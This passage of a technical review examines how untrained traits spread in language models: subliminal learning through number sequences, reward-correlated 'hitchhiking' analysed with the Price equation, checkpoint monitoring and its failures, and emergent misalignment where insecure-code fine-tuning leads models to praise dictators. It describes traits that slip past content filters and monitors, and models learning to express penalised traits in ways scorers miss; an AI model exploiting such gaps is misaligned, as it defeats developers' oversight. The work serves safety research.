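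The reason is easiest to see when the student minimises half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Suppose the teacher's training changed its parameters by a small amount Δ. Let J be the table of slopes of the outputs with respect to the parameters, on the inputs used to train the student. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, and the student's first step is

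ηJᵀJΔ

The inner product of this step with the teacher's change is

Δ·(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

which is a squared length and so cannot be negative. It is zero only if the teacher's training did not affect its outputs on these inputs, to first order. If the teacher acquired its trait by a gradient step on some loss of its own, then Δ points down that loss, and the student's step lowers it too.

The theorem covers only one small step, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps might not stay aligned with the teacher's change. As the teacher moves further from the common starting point, its outputs at first give the student a clearer signal, but the student may recover a smaller fraction of the change. The theorem also concerns the teacher's change as a whole, so a student could move towards the teacher overall but away from it on a particular trait.

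In the toy model with k = 1, a teacher trained to raise the trait z passes on part of its gain to a student trained only to match the teacher's y. The slope of z is 1 for both parameters, so a step of 0.1 raises the teacher's u and h by 0.1 each. This moves z from 0.5 to 0.7 and y from 0 to 0.1. A student with the same starting values matches this y by moving u to 0.1. Its h stays at 0.5, so its z rises by 0.1 to 0.6, half the teacher's gain. If k = 0, the teacher raises z through h alone and its y does not change. The student already matches that y, so training leaves its z at 0.5.

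#### From parameters to instructions

The owl experiment does not quite meet the theorem's conditions, because the teacher was the original model with an extra instruction, and its parameters had not changed. But Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found, in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, that the instruction shifts the network's activations, the numbers that its layers pass on, by a roughly constant amount called a steering vector. Adding a constant to activations is equivalent to changing a bias parameter, so an instructed teacher behaves much like one whose parameters have changed.

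When Blank and colleagues removed this vector while the teacher was generating numbers, students acquired almost none of the trait. Fine-tuning installed a similar vector in the student, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the trait. The vector also helped predict which preferences would transfer. For four of the 16 animals tested, adding the corresponding vector to the original model never made it name the animal, and none of those four preferences transferred.

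A steering vector is probably not the whole explanation. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a skill, counting letters, transferred subliminally. The best steering vector raised accuracy from 27.3% to 48.8%, but the best student reached 59.8%.

### Gradient alignment over a whole training run

Cloud and colleagues also found subliminal learning in a small network that recognises handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of images. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, used this network to test what happens after the first training step. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's three spare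 outputs on images of random noise.

Over 100 runs, the students classified 55.28% of real digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. The standard deviation was 10.48 points, and individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the gradient of the student's training loss with the gradient of its error on digits. The inner product was positive on 78% of steps, so a step that reduced the training loss also tended to reduce the digit error. But the gradients were only weakly aligned, with a mean cosine of 0.0075.

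A rough calculation shows how such a small number could matter. The student took about 295 steps. If all the steps had the same length and followed the raw gradient, an average cosine of 0.0075 would move the student about 2.2 step lengths in the direction that improves digit recognition. For 78% of steps to be positive, the cosine must have varied by roughly 0.01 from step to step. Independent variation of that size adds up to only about 0.17 step lengths. (The student trained with Adam, which rescales the steps, so the real figures will differ.)

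Kitkana and Arora then removed the part of each gradient that would have reduced the digit error. Digit accuracy fell to 10.14%, while the student learned to match the spare outputs as well as before. Removing a component whose cosine with the gradient is c reduces a step's progress on the loss being trained by a fraction c², about 0.006% here. A trait can therefore depend heavily on a component of the gradient that contributes little to the scored task.

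However, the intervention changed the gradient only on steps where the gradient would have reduced the digit error. This biased training against digit recognition, and the error rose markedly. A cleaner test would remove both the helpful and the harmful components. Still, the original students' success is hard to explain without the coupling, which was positive on most steps and strongest early in training, when they learned fastest.

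#### A real counterpart of h

In this network, the weights that connect the last hidden layer to the ten digit outputs correspond to h. The student's loss does not involve those outputs, so these weights get no gradient and keep their starting values. Digit recognition improves because the hidden layers change.

The unchanged weights still matter. When Brockers and colleagues gave them new random values before training the student, accuracy stayed at chance. In *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, Chauhan and Shah found that freezing the student's input weights prevented the transfer, but freezing its output weights did not. A developer who checks only the parameters that read a trait out of the network could therefore miss a large change in that trait.

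### Hidden from the reader but not from the loss

Subliminal learning can look like the transfer of a trait that does not affect the loss, because people can't see a preference for owls in a list of numbers. Cloud and colleagues inspected many examples by hand and found no sign of the trait, and language models prompted to look for it did not reliably detect it either.

In subliminal learning, the student's loss measures how well it predicts the teacher's numbers, and a student that shares the teacher's preference predicts them slightly better. Blank and colleagues tested this by adding the teacher's steering vector to the original model without any training, and the model's loss on the teacher's outputs fell. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* traces most of the signal to a few places in the text where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. Leaving those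 places out of the loss mostly prevented the preference from transferring. The evaluator cannot see the preference, because the scoring rule refers only to numbers, but the preference still affects the loss. Subliminal learning is therefore no exception to the rule that gradient descent does not change traits that have no effect on the loss.

Filtering training data by its content may not be enough to keep a trait out. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) found in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* that preferences pass through faithful paraphrases of other text, even when the text contradicts the preference.

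The experiments are weaker evidence about how often ordinary training carries traits along. Their data come from a teacher that has the trait, so any change that makes the student more like the teacher tends to reduce the loss. Most training data do not come from such a teacher, and reducing the loss could strengthen a given trait, weaken it, or barely change it.

### When the teacher and student are different models

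In the experiments by Cloud and colleagues, a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, passed on its preferences to students based on the same model but not to students based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version.

The toy model offers a simple explanation for the failures. Suppose the teacher still has k = 1, but the student has k = −1. Matching the teacher's output of 0.1 still moves the student's u to 0.1, but this lowers its z from 0.5 to 0.4. If two networks encode a trait differently, training on the same outputs can move it in different directions. Blank and colleagues found something similar in real models, where steering vectors from OLMo, another open model, made OLMo worse at predicting numbers from a Qwen teacher.

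Later experiments show that a shared starting point helps a lot but is not strictly necessary. Brockers and colleagues gave the student in the digit experiment entirely new hidden layers, and it still learned to recognise digits as long as it shared the teacher's output weights and had enough spare outputs.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compares language models whose training histories are known. The main set consists of versions of Pythia-160M, a small model with 160 million parameters, that differ in initial weights, training data order, or both. Tang and colleagues counted how often a student became more likely than any control student to name the target animal.

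| What teacher and student share | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The gains are in percentage points of probability. All four rates are well above chance, but without shared initial weights the effect is usually very small.

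The signal in the numbers can also be quite simple. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the training data with a random draw that preserved only how often the teacher used each number. This kept 40 to 92% of the transfer between identical models in Pythia but only 5 to 36% in OLMo, so order and context probably matter more in OLMo.

### The dispute over LoRA and Adam

The first-order formula applies to any gradient step, but researchers disagree about which kinds of training produce subliminal learning in language models. They disagree partly about LoRA, which trains two thin matrices and adds their product to the original weight matrix. The width of these thin matrices, called the rank, limits how many independent directions the change can have. For a weight matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full fine-tuning can adjust 16 million numbers independently, while LoRA at rank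 1 adjusts only 8,000.

Blank and colleagues found subliminal learning only with LoRA and an adaptive optimiser such as Adam. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, full fine-tuning did not strengthen the target preference. Plain SGD reached a similarly low training loss but did not transfer the trait. They attribute SGD's failure to a few LoRA parameters with very large gradients, which dominate its steps and obscure the weak signal along the steering vector. Adam reduces this problem by evening out the step sizes.

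Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about LoRA in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Transfer rose and then fell as they increased the rank, and it disappeared under full fine-tuning. It also depended on the instructions that preceded the conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the instructions used in training, but in only 12.9% without them, compared with 8.9% for the original model. A test that doesn't use the training instructions could therefore miss most of an acquired trait.

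In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) found that a trait transferred under two conditions that were supposed to prevent it: full fine-tuning with Adam and, after a search for suitable settings, LoRA with plain SGD. They gave the teacher its preference through a specially trained steering vector, which produced a stronger signal than an instruction. Each of these setups still used either LoRA or Adam, but Tang and colleagues used neither and found transfer in Pythia-160M with full fine-tuning and plain SGD. SGD needed a much higher learning rate than Adam. Neither LoRA nor Adam is therefore necessary for transfer, although Pythia-160M is far smaller than the models in which Blank and colleagues found no effect.

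Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, explain much of the conflict. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer no longer rose and then fell, but declined steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. With 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that loved cats, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. More unique examples strengthened the transfer and made it possible with plain SGD, but full fine-tuning needed orders of magnitude more data than rank 2. For every setting, they reported the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer among students that still wrote coherent text, so a typical run might show less transfer.

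Rank may matter less in other models. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) used Qwen3-VL, which handles images as well as text, and found that the gain in the target answer's log-probability fell only from 3.87 at rank 8 to 3.42 at rank 256. Students of a teacher with a preference for cats still generated cats more often than the original model did, even after full fine-tuning.

In the toy model, restricting the training can create a coupling. When k = 0, u and h are separate. But if an adapter can change them only together and by equal amounts, training that raises u from 0 to 1 also raises h by 1, and the trait goes from 0.5 to 1.5. The adapter has in effect replaced two separate parameters with one pleiotropic parameter. An adapter that could change them only by opposite amounts would instead lower the trait to −0.5, so the restriction alone does not explain why students acquire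 the teacher's preference rather than its opposite.

Feng and colleagues suggest that restricted training favours simple solutions. A fully fine-tuned student can fit the numbers in many ways unrelated to cats. A student with less freedom, or with more examples to fit at once, may more easily reproduce the single shift that generated them all. As evidence, they report that penalising large weight changes let a rank-256 adapter acquire the preference about as strongly as an unpenalised rank-8 adapter.

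Other penalties can have the opposite effect. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports less transfer when a penalty keeps the student's outputs close to the original model's early in training and then fades. Kitkana and Arora tried the same method on the digit network, where it mostly delayed the transfer, and accuracy still reached 48.97%. The language-model study also found that traits can spike and then recede during fine-tuning, so a developer who measures a trait only at the end may be misled about the penalty's effect.

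## Unscored traits that correlate with reward in reinforcement learning

Subliminal learning needs a teacher that already has the trait, but in reinforcement learning a model trains on its own answers, and the evaluator scores each answer as a whole. If correct answers tend to be longer or more agreeable than wrong ones, training that makes correct answers more likely also makes long or agreeable answers more common. Soubki and colleagues call this "trait hitchhiking" and describe it with the Price equation, George Price's 1970 formula for how selection changes the average of a trait.

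Even when only one network is trained, raising the probability of one answer lowers the combined probability of the others, because the probabilities always add up to 1. We can therefore apply the Price equation by treating the answers as a population and a training step as a generation.

### The Price equation for one training step

Take a fixed set of prompts. Write Pr(x, a) for the probability of drawing prompt x and getting answer a from the current model. A scorer s(x, a) measures the trait in that answer. For example, s could be 1 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 if it does not. The trait level is the average score:

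T = E[s] = Σ Pr(x, a) · s(x, a)

A training step changes the probabilities to Pr′ and may change the scores to s + Δs. Define

ω(x, a) = Pr′(x, a) / Pr(x, a)

so that ω = 1.2 means that the step made the answer 20% more likely. (This requires that no answer goes from impossible to possible, which is true of a language model when nothing cuts off its less likely words.) The new probabilities add up to 1, so the average of ω under the old ones is also 1. The new trait level is

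T′ = Σ Pr′ · (s + Δs) = Σ Pr · ω · (s + Δs) = E[ωs] + E[ωΔs]

Subtracting the old level, E[s], which equals E[ω]E[s], gives the Price equation:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs]

The covariance is the selection term. It is positive if the step raised the probability of answers with high trait scores more than answers with low ones. The second term, transmission, is the average change in an answer's trait score, weighted by the new probabilities.

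The transmission term is zero for a trait defined on outputs, such as agreeing with the user, because a given answer has the same trait value whichever version of the model wrote it (Δs = 0). The term can be nonzero for a trait defined inside the network, because the same text can produce different activations after the gradient step.

Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, notes that the covariance equals the trait's variance times the slope of fitness against the trait. Selection therefore requires variation in the trait. If none of a model's sampled answers flatter the user, reinforcement learning cannot select for flattery, however much reward flattery would earn.

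### Four answers worked by hand

Suppose a model can give four possible answers to one prompt. The evaluator rewards correctness and does not score chattiness. One training step makes correct answers 20% more likely and wrong answers 20% less likely.

| Answer | Old probability | ω | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, chatty | 0.40 | 1.2 | 0.48 |
| Correct, terse | 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.12 |
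| Wrong, chatty | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Wrong, terse | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.24 |

The share of chatty answers rises from 0.60 to 0.64. The Price equation gives the same change. The average of ωs is 0.40 × 1.2 + 0.20 × 0.8 = 0.64, and subtracting 1 × 0.60 leaves a covariance of 0.04. Chattiness rises because 80% of correct answers are chatty, compared with 40% of wrong ones. If the two percentages were equal, the same step would not change the share of chatty answers.

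More steps of this kind would make every answer correct and 80% of them chatty. The 80% figure assumes training multiplies the probabilities of all equally rewarded answers by the same factor. According to *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026), this is true of natural gradient ascent, which measures the length of a step by the change in output probabilities instead of the change in parameters. Natural gradient ascent on a list of answers gives the replicator equation, the standard model of competing types in evolutionary game theory.

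Ordinary gradient ascent changes the ratios among correct answers. It raises a correct answer's logit (the number the model converts into a probability) in proportion to how likely the answer already is, so common correct answers gain on rare ones. In the example, with one adjustable logit per answer and very small steps, about 98% of answers are chatty by the time 99% are correct. The evaluator scored chatty and terse correct answers equally. The update rule turned an initial majority into near-fixation and, unlike drift, would do so in every run.

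### A table of answers

The first experiment by Soubki and colleagues has the same structure on a larger scale. Their model is a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each, and each of the 8,192 prompt-answer pairs has its own logit. They gave every pair a random quality, which set its chance of earning a reward, and a yes-or-no trait that was correlated with quality but did not affect the reward. They trained the table with 2,000 GRPO updates.

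The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. The size of the change depends on the strength of the correlation. Suppose half of the pairs have the trait and the correlation behind it is 0.5. If training ended with the best of the 16 answers on every prompt, about 83% of answers would have the trait.

The table has no hidden layers for a trait and a skill to share. But raising one logit makes an answer more likely, along with every property it has. This is pleiotropy, because one parameter affects several traits, and the gradient coupling between trait and reward describes it too. Reinforcement learning therefore resembles the selection of whole candidates in one respect, although it selects among answers rather than networks.

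### When following a hint pays

The second experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with half a billion parameters, and the arithmetic questions with suggested answers. Each run had 100 updates, and for each update the model answered 16 new questions eight times each. Soubki and colleagues varied how often the suggested answer was right, added a condition without suggestions, and ran each condition with three random seeds.

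To measure hint-following, they gave the trained model 512 questions, each in two versions with different wrong hints. They took the rate at which the model chose the first wrong option when the hint suggested it, and subtracted the rate at which it chose that option when the hint suggested the other one. A model that ignores hints scores 0, and one that always copies them scores 1. The measure is a difference between two trait levels, so they applied the Price equation to each version of the question and subtracted the results.

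The table compares their findings with the reward that two simple strategies would earn. A model that guesses at random is right 25% of the time.

| Hint accuracy in training | Reward for always copying | Reward for always choosing another option at random | Hint-following after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 30% | near 0 |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | near 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 17% | nearly complete |
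| 75% | 75% | 8% | nearly complete |
| 90% | 90% | 3% | nearly complete |

At 25%, copying earns no more reward than guessing, but at 50% and above it earns far more. Very small models are poor at mental arithmetic, and this one could answer in at most 16 tokens (words or word fragments), so copying was probably the easiest way to earn more reward.

Hint-following therefore affected the loss even though the evaluator could not see it, because an increase in it raised the average reward. Chattiness in the four-answer example is different, because making a wrong answer chattier does not make it correct. Soubki and colleagues introduce hitchhiking with the long-tailed widowbird, whose long tail they say does not itself cause reproductive success. But in the 1982 field experiment they cite, males with artificially lengthened tails mated more, so the long tail itself seems to have increased mating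 success, much as hint-following increased reward.

The effect of a hint also depends on the model's ability. A model that could solve 80% of the questions unaided would lose reward by copying hints that were right half the time, so the same reward and data could train it not to copy them. When hints were 10% accurate, avoiding them would have earned slightly more reward than guessing, but the models did not clearly learn to do so. The advantage was only 5 percentage points, compared with 25 points for copying at 50% accuracy, and 100 updates may have been too few.

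The hints that the trained models followed in the test were all wrong. Following hints had earned reward in training but could only hurt the models in the test, even though the reward rule had no error.

### Features inside the network

The third experiment tracks traits in the activations of Qwen3.5-2B-Base, a 2-billion-parameter model, as it learns to solve GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a layer's activations into simpler components called features, gave 32,768 candidate traits. The experiment measures each feature by its highest activation anywhere in the answer.

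Before training, Soubki and colleagues measured how each feature correlated with correct answers. They kept the five features with the strongest positive correlations (about 0.25 to 0.27), the five with the strongest negative correlations (about −0.37 to −0.40), and five controls with correlations near zero. They read the features at layer 12 and trained only later layers, so training could not change the score of a given text, and the transmission term was zero.

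Over 20 updates, the features positively correlated with reward generally rose and the negatively correlated ones fell. The control features stayed near their starting levels overall, with some temporary movement. Across steps and features, the estimated covariance matched the directly measured change with a correlation of 0.98 ± 0.01 and a slope of 1.02 ± 0.07. In the hint experiment, each condition's seed-averaged estimate ended within 0.033 of the measured change.

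The features changed mostly in the first three to five updates, but the share of correct training answers kept rising, from 16% at the start to 63% at the end. A feature that correlates with success early in training can stop growing while the model keeps improving.

### Why the close fit is not a forecast

The Price equation always holds for a trait with fixed scores, so these agreements are not successful predictions. Calculating ω requires the updated model, which is the result of the training step. The correlation of 0.98 shows that samples of 512 answers were large enough to estimate the covariance well. Soubki and colleagues call the equation an accounting mechanism and do not claim to forecast training.

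Biologists have argued over whether an identity like this is useful. Gardner describes an objection by van Veelen and colleagues, who compare the equation to the footballers' joke that a team wins by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that someone who doesn't know the rules needs that answer, and that the equation is useful because it gives a general definition of selection.

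That generality causes a problem for Soubki and colleagues' definition of a hitchhiker, which is an unscored trait whose average covariance with ω over a run is not zero. For a trait defined on outputs, these covariances add up to the total change in the trait, so any such unscored trait that changes over the run qualifies, even if batch noise caused the change. If the rewards in the four-answer example had been coin flips and the step had happened to produce the same values of ω, the covariance would still have been 0.04.

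The better evidence that reward moved the traits comes from comparing conditions. In the table and hint experiments, Soubki and colleagues kept the reward rule fixed and changed only how the trait related to reward, and the trait changed in response. This comparison is equally convincing without the Price equation.

The control features are weaker evidence that uncorrelated traits don't change. In a follow-up experiment that trained all layers, one control fell by 0.05 to 0.06 through selection in the first three updates of every run, and the uncertainty intervals excluded zero. The most negatively correlated features fell by 0.4 to 0.85. The control may have fallen because the initial correlations pooled answers to different questions, whereas GRPO compares answers to the same question. A feature can be uncorrelated with correctness overall but still differ between better and worse answers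 to the same question.

### A common form for selection and learning

Other researchers have applied the Price equation to learning algorithms. Soubki and colleagues cite work by Lee Altenberg from 1995 that used it to follow chosen properties of a population in a genetic algorithm. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, goes further and uses it to write natural selection, SGD, Adam and most other learning methods in one form:

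Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here f is usually the slope of performance with respect to the parameters, M is a matrix that rescales it, b collects influences such as momentum and weight decay, and ξ is noise. Frank presents this as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis.

Unscored traits may behave differently under selection and gradient descent despite the common form, because M differs. In natural selection, M is the population's covariance matrix, like Lande's G, so it can link u and h by chance. In plain gradient descent, M is a constant multiple of the identity matrix, so it cannot link them. Frank also warns that fitness in the Price equation means the actual change in frequency, which can differ from performance when other forces act.

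### Forecasting an unscored trait

To forecast a step, one has to replace ω with something known beforehand. Under natural gradient ascent ω is approximately 1 + ηA, where A, the advantage, is how much better an answer scored than the average. This gives

ΔT ≈ η · Cov(A, s)

which can be wrong and is therefore worth testing. The best test so far concerns entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Many methods change entropy although the reward does not mention it. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, show that many policy-gradient algorithms naturally reduce it, which leaves the model with less varied answers to learn from.

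*Taming Extreme Tokens* (2026) gives the forecast as

ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(log π, A)

where H is the entropy and π is the probability of the chosen token. If the tokens that the model already favours also tend to earn more reward, training makes them even more likely and entropy falls. A small fraction of tokens dominates the covariance in practice, so an average over a few answers may be unreliable.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, compared this forecast with the measured changes in a 7-billion-parameter model during GRPO training. The correlation was generally small in all five set-ups. They suspect the optimiser caused the mismatch, because the formula assumes SGD-style steps and they trained with AdamW. The contrast with the earlier 0.98 shows how much of that agreement came from calculating ω after the fact.

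Jin and colleagues also found that a training setting can reverse the direction in which an unscored trait, entropy, changes. GRPO usually includes clipping, which stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by a set fraction within one batch of answers. Entropy collapsed when the limit was 20% but increased when they raised it to 28%, which lets the probability of rare tokens rise further, even though the reward and data were the same. In another model, making four updates per batch instead of one lowered the final entropy from 0.136 to 0.038. A developer therefore cannot tell whether a trait will increase or decrease from its correlation with reward alone.

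Forecasting a whole training run is harder still, because the covariance changes as the model does. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* notes that the covariances of one generation need not hold in the next, and calls this the Price equation's "dynamical insufficiency". *A stochastic version of the Price equation* shows that one can still apply the equation repeatedly if a population has only two types, because the average then determines the whole distribution, or if one assumes that a continuous trait is normally distributed. A language model has far too many possible answers to be treated as two types, and nobody has shown that an assumption like normality would work.

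### When the same text gets a new score

The third experiment trained only the later layers, which kept it simple, but developers rarely train that way. In the follow-up, Soubki and colleagues trained all 24 layers, so the layer-12 score of a given text could change. The average size of the transmission term was then 55% of the observed change for the positively correlated features and 2% for the negatively correlated ones.

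One feature had been positively correlated with correct answers, yet its average level fell by about 0.05 over the first three updates. Selection raised the level by about 0.10, because answers that activated the feature became more common, but transmission lowered it by about 0.15, because the same text now activated the feature less. A developer who watched only the average would have thought that training was making such answers rarer. The pattern was the same in all three runs and in fresh samples.

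### Monitoring a trait across checkpoints

Soubki and colleagues follow a trait through training by comparing pairs of checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model.

1. Choose a scorer that turns a prompt and an answer into a number, and a fixed set of prompts that the model does not train on.
2. Sample several hundred answers from the earlier checkpoint and score them. For an internal trait, also score the same texts with the later checkpoint.
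3. Compute the probability of each sampled answer under both checkpoints and divide the later by the earlier to get ω. The sampling settings must be the same for both.
4. Calculate the covariance of ω and the scores, using the sample's own average of ω, which will not be exactly 1. For an internal trait, add the average of ωΔs.
5. Draw fresh answers from both checkpoints, score them, and compare the difference in their averages with the estimate.
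6. Add up the changes over successive pairs of checkpoints to follow the trait through the run.

For an output trait, the fresh samples already show the change, but calculating the covariance as well can reveal much smaller changes. If half of the answers have a trait and each sample contains 512 answers, the difference between two fresh samples has a standard error of about 0.031. With the spread of ω typical of the third experiment, the covariance estimate has a standard error of about 0.007, because it uses the same answers for both checkpoints and most of the sampling noise cancels. A developer can also find and read the answers that contributed most to the covariance.

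The full check requires generating many extra answers. The third experiment generated 30,720 answers per run for measurement, six times as many as for training. Much of this came from measuring every step against fresh samples, so a developer could generate fewer answers by making the comparison less often.

### Where the monitoring fails

Large updates make the estimates unreliable. When an update makes a few sampled answers far more likely and the rest far less likely, those few dominate the covariance. The effective sample size, (Σω)²/Σω², measures how many equally weighted answers would be as informative. In the third experiment, it stayed between 369 and 485 out of 512 from one update to the next. In the all-layers experiment, it was only 6 to 12 across the first three updates, and the selection estimate for one control feature had the wrong sign in one run. The overall correlation between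 estimated and measured changes was still 0.9993, because the largest changes also came from those updates. Without those updates, it was 0.90. Using checkpoints that are closer together makes the estimates more reliable.

Rare traits are easy to miss. If one answer in 1,000 has a trait, a sample of 512 answers contains no example of it about 60% of the time, and the estimated selection on that trait is then zero. A dormant behaviour may never appear unless the prompts include its cue.

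The scorer can also stop measuring what it first measured. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracks seven fixed directions in the activations of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to detect when narrow fine-tuning causes dangerous behaviour elsewhere. Over 468 checkpoints, the monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous ones and raised a false alarm on 2.0% of the safe ones. At those rates, if one checkpoint in 100 were dangerous, about two-thirds of the alarms would be false. Harmless fine-tuning also shifted the activations substantially, and the paper concludes that the monitor may need to be recalibrated to work reliably in new settings.

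Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for an undesirable trait from the reward. That makes the trait visible to the evaluator, but the model may then learn to express it in ways the scorer misses. The developer would need a second scorer, kept out of training, to tell whether the trait had really declined.

All of this requires a scorer. A developer who does not know that a hidden trait exists has nothing to use as s, and the Price equation does not provide it. Tracking every feature of a sparse autoencoder helps only partly. With 32,768 features and a 5% significance threshold, about 1,600 would seem to change by chance alone, and the developer could not tell from a real change in an unlabelled feature whether it was harmful. Soubki and colleagues raise the possibility of tracking a "misaligned concept vector" inside the network, but they describe the case as hypothetical and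 idealised, and someone would first have to find a reliable vector.

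## Whether hidden misbehaviour is carried along in language models

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained security holes. The model learned to write insecure code, and also began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when people asked it about other subjects. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. It is the best-studied case in which training on one kind of bad behaviour changes behaviour that nobody scored.

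### Insecure code and bad advice

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises two controls used by Betley and colleagues. The effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the code was insecure but the user had asked for it for educational purposes. The second control is more informative because the model learned to write the same insecure code but still mostly behaved well elsewhere. The size of the effect depends heavily on the test. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, suspect that the choice of questions inflated the higher figure.

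The loss measured only how well the model predicted the code. Praise for dictators never appeared in the training text, so training could not select answers that contained it. In the arithmetic experiment with hints, by contrast, the model followed hints in the same answers that earned reward. Training on code can change answers about politics only through parameters that affect both, which makes this pleiotropy. The educational control shows that the wording of the requests in the training data also affects how far the change spreads.

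Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. For each subject, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers. Wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, but correct ones did not. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model, when a grader rewarded inaccurate answers. Because a reward is a single number, with far less information than an example answer, Wang and colleagues suspect that training draws on something the model already represents.

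They looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, comparing 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning. Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. The most effective, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed such answers. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found such features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature raised misalignment to as much as 62%. They also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

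### Why the model learns the broad change

A model could reduce the loss on insecure code by learning to write bad code and changing nothing else. A small variation on the toy model shows why it might not. Let n be a parameter that affects only code, and let b be a persona parameter that affects code three times as strongly and also affects everything else:

y = n + 3b

z = b

L = ½(y − 1)²

Here y is how insecure the code is and z is misbehaviour on other subjects. Both parameters start at zero. The slope for b is always three times the slope for n, so b moves three times as far, and training ends at n = 0.1 and b = 0.3. The persona accounts for 90% of the insecure code, and misbehaviour on other subjects has risen from 0 to 0.3. The purely narrow solution, n = 1 and b = 0, fits the data equally well but is about three times as far from the starting point.

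The explanation holds only if pretraining has already built a persona that strongly affects the model's behaviour on many subjects, and some evidence supports this. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Soligo and colleagues argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues varied the learning schedule in search of a narrower solution, but found no strong run in which the model fitted the training data equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They also found that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

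A rival explanation is that fine-tuning erodes earlier safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial alignment lost more of it (r = −0.60), although they acknowledge that such models may be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. Erosion can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues got about as much misalignment from a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training.

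#### Measuring the coupling directly

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) measured gradient coupling in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The trait was the log-probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions minus that of aligned answers. The coupling was the inner product of the trait's gradient with the first Adam step on each dataset. In 69% of 75 groups of questions, the step for insecure code raised the trait more than the step for the same code with an educational request. The difference was only about 7% of the coupling the two datasets had in common.

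That common part makes it hard to use coupling as an alarm. The cosine with the trait's gradient was 0.019 for insecure code, 0.023 for harmless chat and 0.032 for insecure code paired with the wrong requests. All three are thousands of times larger than the cosine for a random direction, but their order does not match how dangerous the datasets are. After 375 steps, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version. The original control thus failed in this model, even though the difference in gradients was in the expected direction.

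Nadaf's interventions provide stronger evidence. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf gave the model identical text under instructions describing the speaker as either reckless or careful, and extracted the few directions along which its activations differed. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the extracted directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

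However, removing the directions during training also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was being trained to give. Adherence to this narrow task fell from 0.902 to zero. Both behaviours would disappear if one persona carries them, but also if the intervention simply left the model unable to represent a bad adviser. Nadaf did not run the test that would distinguish these explanations. Removing the directions from an already fine-tuned model eliminated only 36% of the misalignment.

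Blocking the same directions in the weight gradient had almost no effect (26.6% against 26.7%). The weight changes that produce a persona evidently do not lie along the persona's direction in the activations. Nadaf had more success with weight directions taken from models that were already misaligned, but misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. A direction that controls behaviour in the activations may therefore not identify the parameters a developer needs to protect.

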